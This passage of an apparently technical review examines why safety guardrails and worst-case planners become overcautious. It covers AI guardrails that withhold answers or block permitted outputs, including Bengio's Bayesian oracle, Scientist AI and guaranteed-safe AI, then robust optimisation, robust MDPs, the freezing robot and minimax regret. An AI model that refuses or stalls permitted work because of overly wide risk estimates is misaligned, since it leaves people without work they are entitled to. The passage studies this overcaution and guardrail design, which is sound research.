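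In another of their examples, a proposed system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, overcaution counts as a failure. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help somebody make a pathogen and to accept sequences that could benefit human health, so a screener that rejected everything would violate it. Some sequences could do both, and for these a conservative limit on risk will rule out some valuable research.

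Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to skip safety measures that carry a high "safety tax". They argue that guaranteed-safe methods could spread the extra work over time, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system. Reuse would reduce the work of checking plans, but it wouldn't recover the value of good plans that the checks reject.

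Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that is less strict than the maximin rule. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may miss a danger that only the correct member sees. Going by whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but it gives an implausible theory as much say as a plausible one. The guardrail therefore multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm that it predicts, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's prediction. For example:

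| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The guardrail picks theory B and puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for a Bayesian average and 90 per cent for the worst case. If the designer set a limit of 10 per cent, the guardrail would reject this action, while the average would allow it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the guardrail's estimate will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, provided that the true theory was given some probability at the start. They also derive bounds for data that are not independent, but these hold only with a certain probability, and tighter bounds are generally less likely to hold.

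This formula makes very safe actions hard to approve. Suppose the chance of harm is one in a million under the true theory and 90 per cent under its only rival. The guardrail will use the rival's figure until the rival's probability is about a millionth of the true theory's. If the action is perfectly safe, the true theory's product is zero, so the guardrail will keep using the rival's figure as long as the rival has any probability. With more data, the guardrail will eventually approve an action with a small risk, but the smaller the risk, the more data it needs.

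For some safety policies, even the best-engineered guardrail must block some permitted outputs if it is to block every forbidden one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, since those outputs might be ones that nobody would ever want. The paper adds that a guardrail's exclusions could themselves create risk.

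### What happens after a rejection

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that a rejected controller cannot always be switched off safely. In their example, a self-driving car would be in danger if its controller shut down on the road. They therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. The main system would have to meet a full set of driving rules in the conditions it was designed for, while the backup would guarantee a smaller core of safety requirements and rely on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. Monitors would check the main system's assumptions as the car drove and switch to the backup if those assumptions failed, ideally before the car was in danger.

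They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This makes the guarantee easier to obtain. If the world model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model has at least a 90 per cent chance of being safe in reality over 100 steps, but that minimum falls to 37 per cent over 1,000. Shorter approvals therefore let the designer use a less accurate model, but the system has to rely on the safe mode more often.

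*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares releasing an answer with withholding it. The system, Scientist AI, predicts the probability of a specified harm in each case. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold compared with withholding it. Withholding can then trigger a fallback policy. This comparison avoids one kind of overcaution, which is blocking an answer just because the situation is already dangerous.

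Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to very small risks. Raising the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 10 per cent to 18 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block both answers, although the second adds about 80,000 times as much risk as the first. The measure of the whole system's safety compares the system's risk with the risk of never answering, so a system that withheld every answer would get a perfect score of zero, however useful its answers would have been.

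Bengio and colleagues assume in their safety analysis that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. They write that if abstaining is itself risky, the threshold for abstaining needs a separate analysis and an agent needs a conservative default action or policy for when its proposed action looks too dangerous. Without one, a guardrail on a boat's autopilot could reject every correction as potentially harmful while the boat drifted further off course.

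## The view that the uncertainty sets are badly drawn

Many researchers in operations research and robust control accept the maximin rule but blame paralysis on the uncertainty sets designers give it. In their view, a planner usually freezes because its set contains combinations of errors that would hardly ever occur. Removing those combinations would make the worst case milder, so more plans would be acceptable.

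Suppose a robot has to complete 50 steps in a row, and a failure at any step ruins the job. Under the nominal model, each step fails 1 per cent of the time. The designer doesn't fully trust that figure, so the uncertainty set lets a "bad" step fail 5 per cent of the time. The plan's worst-case chance of success depends on how many steps can be bad at once:

| Bad steps allowed | Calculation | Chance of success |
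|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99⁵⁰ | 61% |
| At most five | 0.99⁴⁵ × 0.95⁵ | 49% |
| All 50 | 0.95⁵⁰ | 8% |

If declining the job were worth as much as a 30 per cent chance of success, a planner that allowed for 50 bad steps would decline, while one that allowed for five would go ahead, even though both allow for the same uncertainty in any single step. If each step independently had a 5 per cent chance of being bad, more than five would be bad only about 4 per cent of the time, and all 50 would be bad about once in 10⁶⁵ attempts.

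### From Soyster to the price of robustness

Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints* (1973) studies linear programs, which choose quantities to maximise a total within certain limits. It requires the solution to respect those limits for every possible value of the uncertain coefficients. When each coefficient has a separate range, this amounts to setting them all to their worst values at once.

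In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim let the designer cap the number of coefficients in each limit that can take their worst values. The solution must satisfy the limit whichever coefficients those are. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the solution will probably satisfy the limit even when more coefficients vary than the cap allows. Keeping the chance of breaking a limit below 1 per cent requires a cap of only about 1 + 2.33√n for n uncertain coefficients, which is about 24 out of 100, or 105 out of 2,000.

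Suppose a van can carry 2,000 kg, and each box weighs 20 kg, give or take 2 kg. A planner that ignored the uncertainty would load 100 boxes. Soyster's method treats every box as weighing 22 kg and loads 90. With Bertsimas and Sim's cap, the planner can load 97.

Bertsimas and Sim tested their method by choosing the most valuable load from 200 items whose weights were uncertain by 10 per cent. Soyster's method reduced the value of the load by 5.5 per cent compared with ignoring the uncertainty. Capping the number of items whose weights could deviate at about 37 reduced it by only 1.5 per cent, while keeping the chance of an overload below about 0.6 per cent. The method also takes little computation, because the capped problem is still a linear program.

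The savings depend on the errors being independent. If somebody had weighed all the boxes on the same faulty scale, each might be 2 kg heavier than recorded, and the 97 boxes would weigh 2,134 kg in total.

### Structured uncertainty in control

Control engineers ran into a similar problem with H-infinity methods. A basic stability test multiplies a limit on the overall size of the model's error by the most that the system could amplify that error. If the product is less than 1, the system is stable. The test covers every error within that limit, including errors that no real component could produce.

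A plant might have two valves, A and B, each of which may respond more or less strongly than its model predicts. An error in B's response reaches A's input ten times as large, and an error in A's response reaches B's input a tenth as large. A disturbance that goes round the loop is therefore multiplied by 10 × 0.1 = 1 and by the fractional errors of the two valves. If each valve is off by less than 100 per cent, the disturbance shrinks on every trip and the plant stays stable.

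The basic test allows for any error of up to 10 per cent, including one in which the signal sent to valve A also moves valve B directly. The path from B back to A multiplies disturbances by ten, so a stray movement of 10 per cent would sustain itself. If the valves have no such connection, the engineer is protecting the plant against an impossible fault. The usual remedy is a weaker controller, which may leave the plant sluggish.

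Doyle's *Analysis of Feedback Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (1982) introduced a measure that counts only errors with the right structure. If the matrix G describes how the system feeds errors back and Δ describes the errors themselves, this *structured singular value* is:

$$\mu(G) = \frac{1}{\min\{\text{size of } \Delta : \Delta \text{ has the right structure and } \det(I - G\Delta) = 0\}}$$

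The determinant reaches zero when a disturbance can sustain itself, so μ is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest realistic error that could destabilise the system. For the two valves, μ is 1, while the measure that ignores structure is 10.

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, as Braatz, Young and colleagues showed in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994), so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Engineers use upper and lower bounds instead. A design based on the upper bound is safe for errors of the assumed structure and size, but if the bound is loose, some of the conservatism returns.

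### Why rectangular sets are easy to solve

Most robust Markov decision processes use rectangular uncertainty sets. In an *(s,a)-rectangular* set, the worst case can be chosen separately for each pair of state and action. In an *s-rectangular* set, it can be chosen separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked.

Rectangular sets are popular because they let the planner work backward from the end of the plan. It finds the worst model for the last step, records the resulting value, and uses that value to find the worst model for the step before. The choice of model for one step doesn't restrict the choice for any other, so the planner never has to revise a choice. With two possible models for each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, but the planner makes only 50 comparisons to evaluate a plan.

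The drawback is that the worst case may contradict itself. Suppose a drone has to deliver a parcel 3 km away and fly back. It flies at 10 metres a second in still air, and a steady wind of up to 5 metres a second may be blowing along the route in either direction. With a rectangular set, the planner allows for a headwind on both legs:

| Wind | Flight out | Flight back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
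| None | 300 s | 300 s | 600 s |
| Headwind out, tailwind back | 600 s | 200 s | 800 s |
| Headwind both ways | 600 s | 600 s | 1,200 s |

If the battery lasts 900 seconds, the planner refuses the delivery, although the drone could complete it in any steady wind within the range. The refusal would make sense if the wind could change direction during the delivery, because the drone could then face a headwind both ways. Whether the set is badly drawn therefore depends on whether the wind stays steady.

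### Limiting how often things go wrong

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object that a planner with a separate uncertainty set for each state essentially assumes that everything goes wrong at once, which rarely happens. Like Bertsimas and Sim, they cap the number of deviations from the nominal model. A cap of zero gives the nominal planner, and a cap as large as the number of states gives the usual worst-case planner.

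The problem has two versions. In the first, Nature chooses which states are bad before the plan begins, and the planner never finds out which they are. This version is NP-hard even if each state's uncertainty set is a line segment, but it is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. In the second, Nature chooses as the plan unfolds, and the planner learns after each step whether that step was bad. This might suit a helicopter pilot, who would notice a storm, or an investor, who would notice a market crash.

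The planner can solve the second version by keeping track of d, the number of bad steps still allowed. If Q is the value of taking an action and then continuing optimally, the value of being in state s at step t is:

$$v_t(s,d) = \max_a \min\Big\{ Q_t(s,a,d;\ \text{nominal}),\ \ \min_{M \in U_s} Q_t(s,a,d-1;\ M) \Big\}$$

At each step, Nature either follows the nominal model or uses one of its d remaining deviations. When d reaches zero, it can only follow the nominal model. For the 50-step plan with a cap of five deviations, the planner stores six values for each state and step instead of one, a modest increase.

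Mannor and colleagues also show how to choose the cap. If deviations are independent and m of them are expected, the following cap is large enough with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

$$D = m + \frac{L}{3}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18m}{L}}\right), \qquad L = \ln(1/\delta)$$

For 50 steps that each have a 5 per cent chance of being bad, the expected number of bad steps, m, is 2.5. For 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 7.5, so the planner should allow for seven bad steps. Its worst-case chance of success is then 45 per cent. The formula is slightly cautious here, since by exact calculation allowing for five bad steps would be enough.

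They tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers come on most days, but 20 come on random "rush" days. When the cap on rush days was close to the expected number, the planner did about as well as one that knew how likely a rush was. Planning for no rushes or for a rush every day did worse. The simulated rushes were independent, though, as the method requires.

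The cap can make a planner that observes deviations least cautious when it has the most reason to doubt its model. After five deviations, a planner with a cap of five assumes that no more can occur and plans as if the nominal model were exact. But if deviations are independent, past ones don't make future ones less likely, and a long run of them suggests that the nominal model is wrong.

### Factor models

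Errors may also be linked because they have a common cause. A patient's genes, for example, may affect how she responds to a drug at every stage of an illness. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model such links with a small number of *factors*, each of which is a probability distribution over next states. For every state and action, the transition probabilities are a fixed mixture of these factors:

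$$P_{sa} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u^i_{sa}\, w_i$$

The weights u are known and the factors w are uncertain. Changing a factor changes the probabilities in every state that uses it. Because the factors can vary independently, an efficient algorithm can find the best policy.

In one of their experiments, a doctor chooses between three drug doses for a patient who is either in one of five states of health or dead. They compared their planner with one that used an s-rectangular set. The scores below are percentages of what the nominal policy earns when the nominal model is correct. The "random models" are 10,000 transition tables drawn from those within the permitted error.

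| | Error up to 0.05 | Error up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor planner, nominal model | 100.0 | 92.9 |
| Rectangular planner, nominal model | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| Factor planner, random models | 82.1 | 73.8 |
| Rectangular planner, random models | 74.5 | 64.9 |

The factor planner scored higher in every comparison but seems to have provided less protection. At an error of 0.05, its nominal and worst-case scores match those of the nominal policy, which suggests that it chose that policy. The nominal policy's worst score over the rectangular set was 45.8, compared with 52.1 for the rectangular planner. In a second experiment, on when to repair a machine, the factor planner chose the nominal policy at every level of error that Goyal and Grand-Clement tried. They suggest that protection may have been unnecessary there.

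Later work raised a more fundamental doubt about factor models. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that replacing a factor set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it doesn't change a policy's worst-case value. This holds when rewards don't depend on the next state, as in the experiments above.

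Suppose two stages of an illness share a factor. Nature does the most harm by sending the patient to the next states with the lowest value, and those states are the same whichever stage she is coming from. Nature would therefore choose the same distribution for both stages even if it could choose different ones, so requiring the two to match doesn't help the planner.

The factor planner's higher scores therefore came from the size and shape of its set, and a suitable rectangular set would have produced the same policies. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that their result undermines the practical need for models like the factor planner's. The drone is a different case, because the wind that slows it on one leg speeds it up on the other. A set that requires the wind to be the same on both legs rules out the worst case, a headwind on both.

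### Comparing a new policy with the old one

A worst-case planner may also reject an improvement because it judges the old and new policies in different worlds. The standard test accepts a new policy only if its worst value is higher than the old policy's best value. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give an example in which this goes wrong:

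| | Unfavourable world | Favourable world |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | −10 | +10 |
| New policy | −9 | +11 |

The new policy earns 1 more than the old one in both worlds, but the test rejects it because it compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the old policy's best, +10. Even the old policy would fail the test if it were compared with itself.

Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies under the same model. Writing π_B for the old policy, or *baseline*, they solve:

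$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in U}\ \big[\,V(\pi, M) - V(\pi_B, M)\,\big]$$

The baseline scores zero, so the solution never scores below zero. If the true world is in the set, the new policy will do at least as well as the old one. The planner can adopt improvements in states where its model is accurate and keep the baseline elsewhere.

The best solution may involve choosing at random. Suppose the baseline earns 2 in one world and 1 in another, while option A earns 3 and 1, and option B earns 2 and 2. A beats the baseline only in the first world and B only in the second, so neither guarantees a gain, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gains 0.5 on average in both worlds.

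This problem is NP-hard even with a rectangular set, because the worst case has to be a single model that makes the new policy look bad relative to the old one. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that assumes the planner knows the baseline's effects exactly. This is often reasonable, since a company's data usually come from running its existing policy. In a simulation of customers using a website, the shortcut improved on the baseline even when data were scarce, whereas a planner that relied on its nominal model could do much worse than the baseline. In a simulation of buying and selling electricity with a battery, the shortcut gave the best results in most cases, though the results were averages of only five runs.

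The planner is guaranteed only to do no worse than the baseline, even if the baseline is to stand still while a fire spreads.

### Breaking ties and trading off

A planner can also become less conservative without changing its uncertainty set, by breaking ties better. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) point out that the wind doesn't respond to a drone's plans, so there is little reason to judge those plans only by the worst possible wind. Among the policies with the best worst-case value, they look for one that is also *best-effort*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one.

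In the simplest example, an agent can try to reach a rewarding state in two ways. The first works with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither works, so both have a worst-case value of zero and the maximin rule ranks them equally. The second is better whenever ξ is above 0, so only the policy that always takes it is best-effort.

Their algorithm first finds the policies with the highest worst-case value, then picks those with the highest best-case value. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values change as the model moves away from the worst or best case. They tested it on a robot crossing a slippery grid, where each move came in two versions. One slipped with a fixed probability, and the other with that probability or less. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, tended to choose whichever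 version came first in the list. On a grid of 10,000 states, it chose the better version in 85 per cent of states when that version came first, but in only 21 per cent when it came second. With the extra best-case step, it chose the better version in every state, and the running time rose from about 49 to 54 seconds.

This method takes little computation and doesn't weaken the worst-case guarantee, but it only helps when policies tie exactly. The planner still rejects a policy that is slightly worse in the worst case and far better in every other case. The method also doesn't help when the planner's set includes every possible model. Some of those models reward only inaction, so no other policy does at least as well as inaction under every model, and inaction counts as best-effort.

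A designer who is willing to give up some worst-case performance can use the weighted average proposed by Xu and Mannor. In their machine-replacement example, the two extreme weightings gave these costs:

| Policy | Cost under the nominal model | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on the nominal model | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| All weight on the worst case | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Full protection raises the nominal cost and cuts the worst-case cost, each by about 12 per cent. The designer can choose a compromise between the nominal policy and full protection after seeing what each option costs. When Xu and Mannor drew running costs at random from their ranges, policies close to the nominal one did well on average but did worse on measures that heavily penalised expensive outcomes.

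### The freezing robot

The best-known case of a planner paralysed by a bad model is the *freezing robot problem*, which Trautman and Krause described in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A robot moving through a crowd predicts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids them all. As the crowd gets denser, the predictions cover more of the floor until every path looks unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a person in its place would usually get through.

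The planners that Trautman and Krause criticised used probabilities rather than the maximin rule, but they had a flaw similar to that of a rectangular set. They predicted each person's movements separately and did not account for how people would react to the robot. Their predictions therefore included futures in which everybody kept walking as though the robot were not there.

Trautman and Krause argued that making the individual predictions more precise or artificially limiting their spread, as other researchers had tried, would not be enough to fix the problem. Suppose several people are walking abreast towards a robot that is 60 cm wide, with gaps of 50 cm between them. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence, it would find no way through. But if two neighbours each moved 10 cm aside, the gap between them would grow to 70 cm. People in crowds constantly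 make room for one another like this, and a robot whose model leaves this out will miss most of the usable paths.

Trautman and Krause built a model that predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, giving low probability to futures in which they come too close together. They tested it on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. Its paths were about as good as those of the real pedestrians, or better, while a planner that only limited the spread of its predictions was much too cautious. But the people in the recordings could not react to the robot, so the test could not show whether they would have made way for it.

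Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested a robot among real people, reporting 488 runs through crowds in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015). A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which performed about as well as a human operator at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. A standard planner that only reacts to nearby obstacles could not cope with more than about 0.55 people per square metre. In this setting, the less conservative planner was also safer, probably because a robot that stops or swerves in a dense crowd gets in people's way.

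### The cost of tighter sets

A more realistic set is often harder to compute with. Finding the worst case of even a single policy is NP-hard for general sets, and the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, without special assumptions about the rewards, rectangular sets are the only ones for which the step-by-step backward method always works. A designer can still use other sets by approximating or by exploiting special structure, but an approximation may be wrong about the worst case, which the planner uses to choose its policy.

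A tighter set may also leave out the true world, and then the maximin guarantee no longer applies. In the 50-step example, a cap of five was reasonable because the bad steps were independent. If instead all 50 steps were bad on one day in 20, when the floor is wet, and none on other days, each step would still have a 5 per cent chance of being bad, so records of individual steps would look the same in both cases. But on wet days the plan would succeed only 8 per cent of the time, not the 49 per cent or more that the planner had counted on.

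The designer can justify the cap only with evidence about which errors occur together. Such evidence is scarce when the errors are rare, and the combinations that matter most may never have occurred. Cohen and Hutter's defence of caution applies here, since a designer can rule out only the combinations that somebody has thought about. A set that is too wide is also easier to notice than one that is too narrow, because the robot stands still and its owner soon complains. A robot whose set is too narrow may work well for years before an accident reveals the error, so commercial pressure is likely to favour narrow sets.

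The crowd robot faces the same difficulty. Most people step aside, but somebody looking at a phone may not. If the uncertainty set includes only people who make way, the robot has no guarantee against hitting someone who doesn't, but if it also includes people who never make way, the robot freezes again. The maximin rule doesn't let the designer include the distracted pedestrian and treat her as unlikely, as a planner that averages over its models would.

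## The view that planners should average over models and learn

A third group of researchers blames the maximin rule itself. They prefer a Bayesian planner that averages over its world models and counts what it might learn from an action as part of that action's value. Other critics still plan for the worst case but measure it by *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy gets in a given world and the highest reward any policy could have gotten there.

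### Three rules and one untried option

Suppose a planner has 100 rounds to play. A known option pays 0.5 a round. An untried option pays either 0.9 every round or 0.1 every round, with equal odds, and the planner can drop it after five rounds. If the untried option pays 0.9, the planner keeps it and earns 90. If it pays 0.1, the planner earns 0.5 during the trial and 47.5 from the known option afterwards, for a total of 48.

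| Plan | Good world | Bad world | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the known option | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Try the new one for five rounds | 90 | 48 | 69 | 2 |
| Try it when a bad option ends everything | 90 | 0 | 45 | 50 |

The worst-case planner never tries the new option, because 48 is less than 50, but the Bayesian planner does, because 69 is more than 50. A *minimax-regret* planner, which picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, also tries the option, because its regret is then at most 2, whereas ignoring the option could lead to a regret of 40. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar choice in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. A heavily penalised agent never took the untried option, while a Bayesian agent tried it with little loss.

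The Bayesian planner's gain comes entirely from learning. If it had to commit to one option for all 100 rounds, the new option would average 0.5 a round, the same as the known one. Because the planner can drop a bad option, trying the new one would be worthwhile even if the chance of the good world were only 5 per cent.

The only change in the last row of the table is that, if the untried option is bad, the first trial ends everything and the planner earns nothing. All three planners then keep the known option, so their disagreement depends partly on whether a planner can undo its mistakes. However, the minimax-regret planner refuses the untried option only if it has to settle on a single plan. If it could choose at random, it would try the option with a probability of 4/9, which would cut its largest expected regret from 40 to about 22.

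Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially rely on trying everything. They study a learner that maximises its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and can ask a mentor for help. In general, any such algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable under ordinary conditions, their algorithm asks less and less often as the number of rounds grows, and its regret approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the basic idea, which is to follow an ordinary learning algorithm in situations close to those where the mentor has already helped, and ask elsewhere. It also requires total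 regret to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer when the damage is irreversible, whereas ordinary guarantees let total regret grow as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### When evidence makes no difference

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret, objected that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" would stop a planner using the maximin rule from behaving as though it were completely ignorant. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) quotes the passage.

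Suppose a hospital's old drug cures 50 per cent of patients, while a new drug might cure any share of them. The hospital could test the new drug on 100 patients and switch if it cures more than 60. If the new drug cures only 40 per cent, the hospital could still switch after a lucky trial, so this plan's worst expected cure rate is slightly below 50 per cent, whereas never switching guarantees an expected rate of exactly 50 per cent. A worst-case planner therefore keeps the old drug even if all 100 patients recover, and a larger trial wouldn't help. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) uses this argument to show that always choosing the known treatment is the only maximin solution.

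*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves something similar for a policymaker who has trial results from other countries but doesn't know how far they apply to her own. Under the maximin rule, she preserves the status quo whatever the results are.

These results concern a planner that decides in advance how to respond to every possible trial, using the uncertainty set it has before the trial. Cohen and Hutter's agent recomputes its set at every step, so it would eventually switch after a good trial. But somebody else would probably have to run the trial, since the agent avoids untested drugs.

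Minimax regret responds to evidence more sensibly. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* reports that, in common settings with trial data, it comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial. Its guidance is less clear when the data cannot settle the question. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if enough doubt would remain even with unlimited data, infinitely many decision rules achieve the smallest worst-case regret, and all of them randomise for at least some results. The policymaker might have to give the new policy to a randomly chosen half of the population, and two equally good rules might lead her to different decisions from the same data.

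### Ignorance that the planner can resolve

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, treat the planner's ignorance as a hidden part of its situation. The recorded data fit several world models, and the planner cannot see which is true, but once it starts acting, every result gives it evidence. They call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the planner cannot see the whole state. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge, and the hidden part here is which world model is true.

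Writing D for the recorded data, the Bayesian planner solves:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{M} P(M \mid D)\, V(\pi, M)$$

After each result, the planner multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave to the result, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the untried option in the 100-round example pays 1 with probability 0.9 in the good world and 0.1 in the bad one, and otherwise pays nothing. If the option pays in the first round, the probability of the good world rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If it pays again in the second, that probability rises to about 99 per cent.

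The policy π in this sum may change its behaviour as these probabilities change, so the planner can value an action partly for what it would reveal. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy depends only on the current state and how the probabilities have shifted since the start. They also prove that a policy based only on the current state can do far worse, however conservative it is.

In one of their examples, a robot has to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which one, but the robot may misread it. A fixed policy that picks the door most likely to be unlocked will push at it forever if it is locked, because nothing in the room changes to make the policy choose another. An adaptive policy moves on to the next door, and in tests it often got out even when only one of the program's several value estimates was accurate.

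This example supports memory more than averaging. A worst-case planner with memory could also try the doors in turn and would succeed by the fourth attempt, whichever door was unlocked. Another of their examples does distinguish the two rules. A driver's records contain many trips along the main roads and a few through a side street that may be quicker. The adaptive driver starts down the side street and doubles back if something is wrong. A worst-case planner with memory would stay on the main road, because leaving it and having to double back would take longer.

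Ni and colleagues state that, in general, a Bayesian planner explores when the expected benefit of resolving an uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the action. They apply their argument to policies that keep learning after deployment, and accept that some conservatism may still be necessary.

The approach is hard to carry out exactly, because nobody can compute the probability of every possible model in a realistic problem. Ghosh and colleagues' program instead keeps a small group of value estimates, gives them equal weight at first, and shifts the weight towards those whose predictions fit what happens. The program can adapt only among possibilities the group already contains. If the driver's records included no side streets, Ghosh and colleagues would expect no improvement over the conservative policy.

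### Minimax regret and unsolvable mazes

A designer who doesn't trust any set of probabilities can still use minimax regret, which doesn't require them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compared minimax regret with worst-case planning and equal-weight averaging by using each rule to build training mazes for a learner that had to find a goal.

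In the worst-case version, a second program, the *adversary*, chose where to put the learner, the goal and up to 50 blocks, and was rewarded more the worse the learner did. This rewarded it for walling off the goal. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the learner cannot tell which of its moves were better. All policies also tie when an uncertainty set includes every possible model. In the averaging version, random placement of the learner, goal and blocks rarely produced anything like a maze.

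The regret version added another learner, the *antagonist*, and paid the adversary the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{regret} \approx \text{antagonist's score} - \text{learner's score}$$

If the adversary walls off the goal, the learner and the antagonist both score zero, so the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the learner cannot. Quick solutions score higher, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the learner still fails. As the learner improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

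Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on two difficult layouts that they had designed by hand, with 50 trials of each method on each layout:

| How the program built the training mazes | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 0% |
| To make the learner fail | 10% | 0% |
| To maximise regret | 40% | 18% |

The regret-trained learner still failed most of the time, though all three methods worked well on the easiest layouts. In a second experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once its pushes could be as strong as the robot's own, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The regret-seeking adversary kept the task possible, and the robot trained against it coped better with unfamiliar weights and levels of friction.

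These experiments concern how a learner trains, but Dennis and colleagues also give an example in which the rules choose between finished policies. The first policy scores 0 in both of two worlds, and the second scores 100 in one world and −1 in the other. A worst-case planner chooses the first policy to avoid the −1. A minimax-regret planner chooses the second policy because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first. Dennis and colleagues also prove a more general result. If some policy succeeds in every world where success is possible, and the scores for success and failure are far enough apart, minimax regret will choose such a policy.

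*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a step-by-step planning algorithm that is exact when the uncertainties are independent of one another.

Minimax regret can also stall learning. Some regret may be unavoidable, for example if the goal lies down one of two corridors that look identical to the learner. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found that once the learner has reduced its regret as far as it can in the worst mazes, the adversary keeps choosing those mazes, and the learner stops improving even if it could still do better in others. They propose a refined version of the rule that lets learning continue.

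### Rare disasters and the choice of prior

Defenders of worst-case planning reply that an average gives little weight to rare disasters. In the version of the 100-round example where a bad option ends everything, the Bayesian planner refuses the option at even odds but would try it if the chance of disaster were below 44 per cent. Dennis and colleagues describe a choice among six policies in five possible worlds. One policy scores 75 in every world, and the other five each score 100 in four worlds and 0 in the remaining one. If the worlds are equally likely, each risky policy averages 80, so a Bayesian planner picks one of them and accepts a one-in-five chance of complete failure. A minimax-regret planner would pick the safe policy.

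A Bayesian can answer that the designer has understated how bad the disaster is. If a disaster that ended everything scored −10,000 instead of 0, the planner would run the trial only if the chance of disaster were below about 0.4 per cent. But its decision would then depend on the disaster's score and probability, which may both be guesses.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) offer a compromise in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner learns as it acts, but it maximises the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent, instead of the average of all outcomes. At 5 per cent, it would accept the potentially fatal trial only if the chance of disaster were below about 2 per cent. This setting also brings back some of the paralysis. In the original version of the example, where a bad option loses only 2 points, the planner would refuse the trial at even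 odds, because the worst 5 per cent of its outcomes would all be 48.

The other objection is that the average depends on the *prior*, the probabilities that the planner starts with. Concern about how to choose them led the statistician Abraham Wald to study worst-case rules, according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

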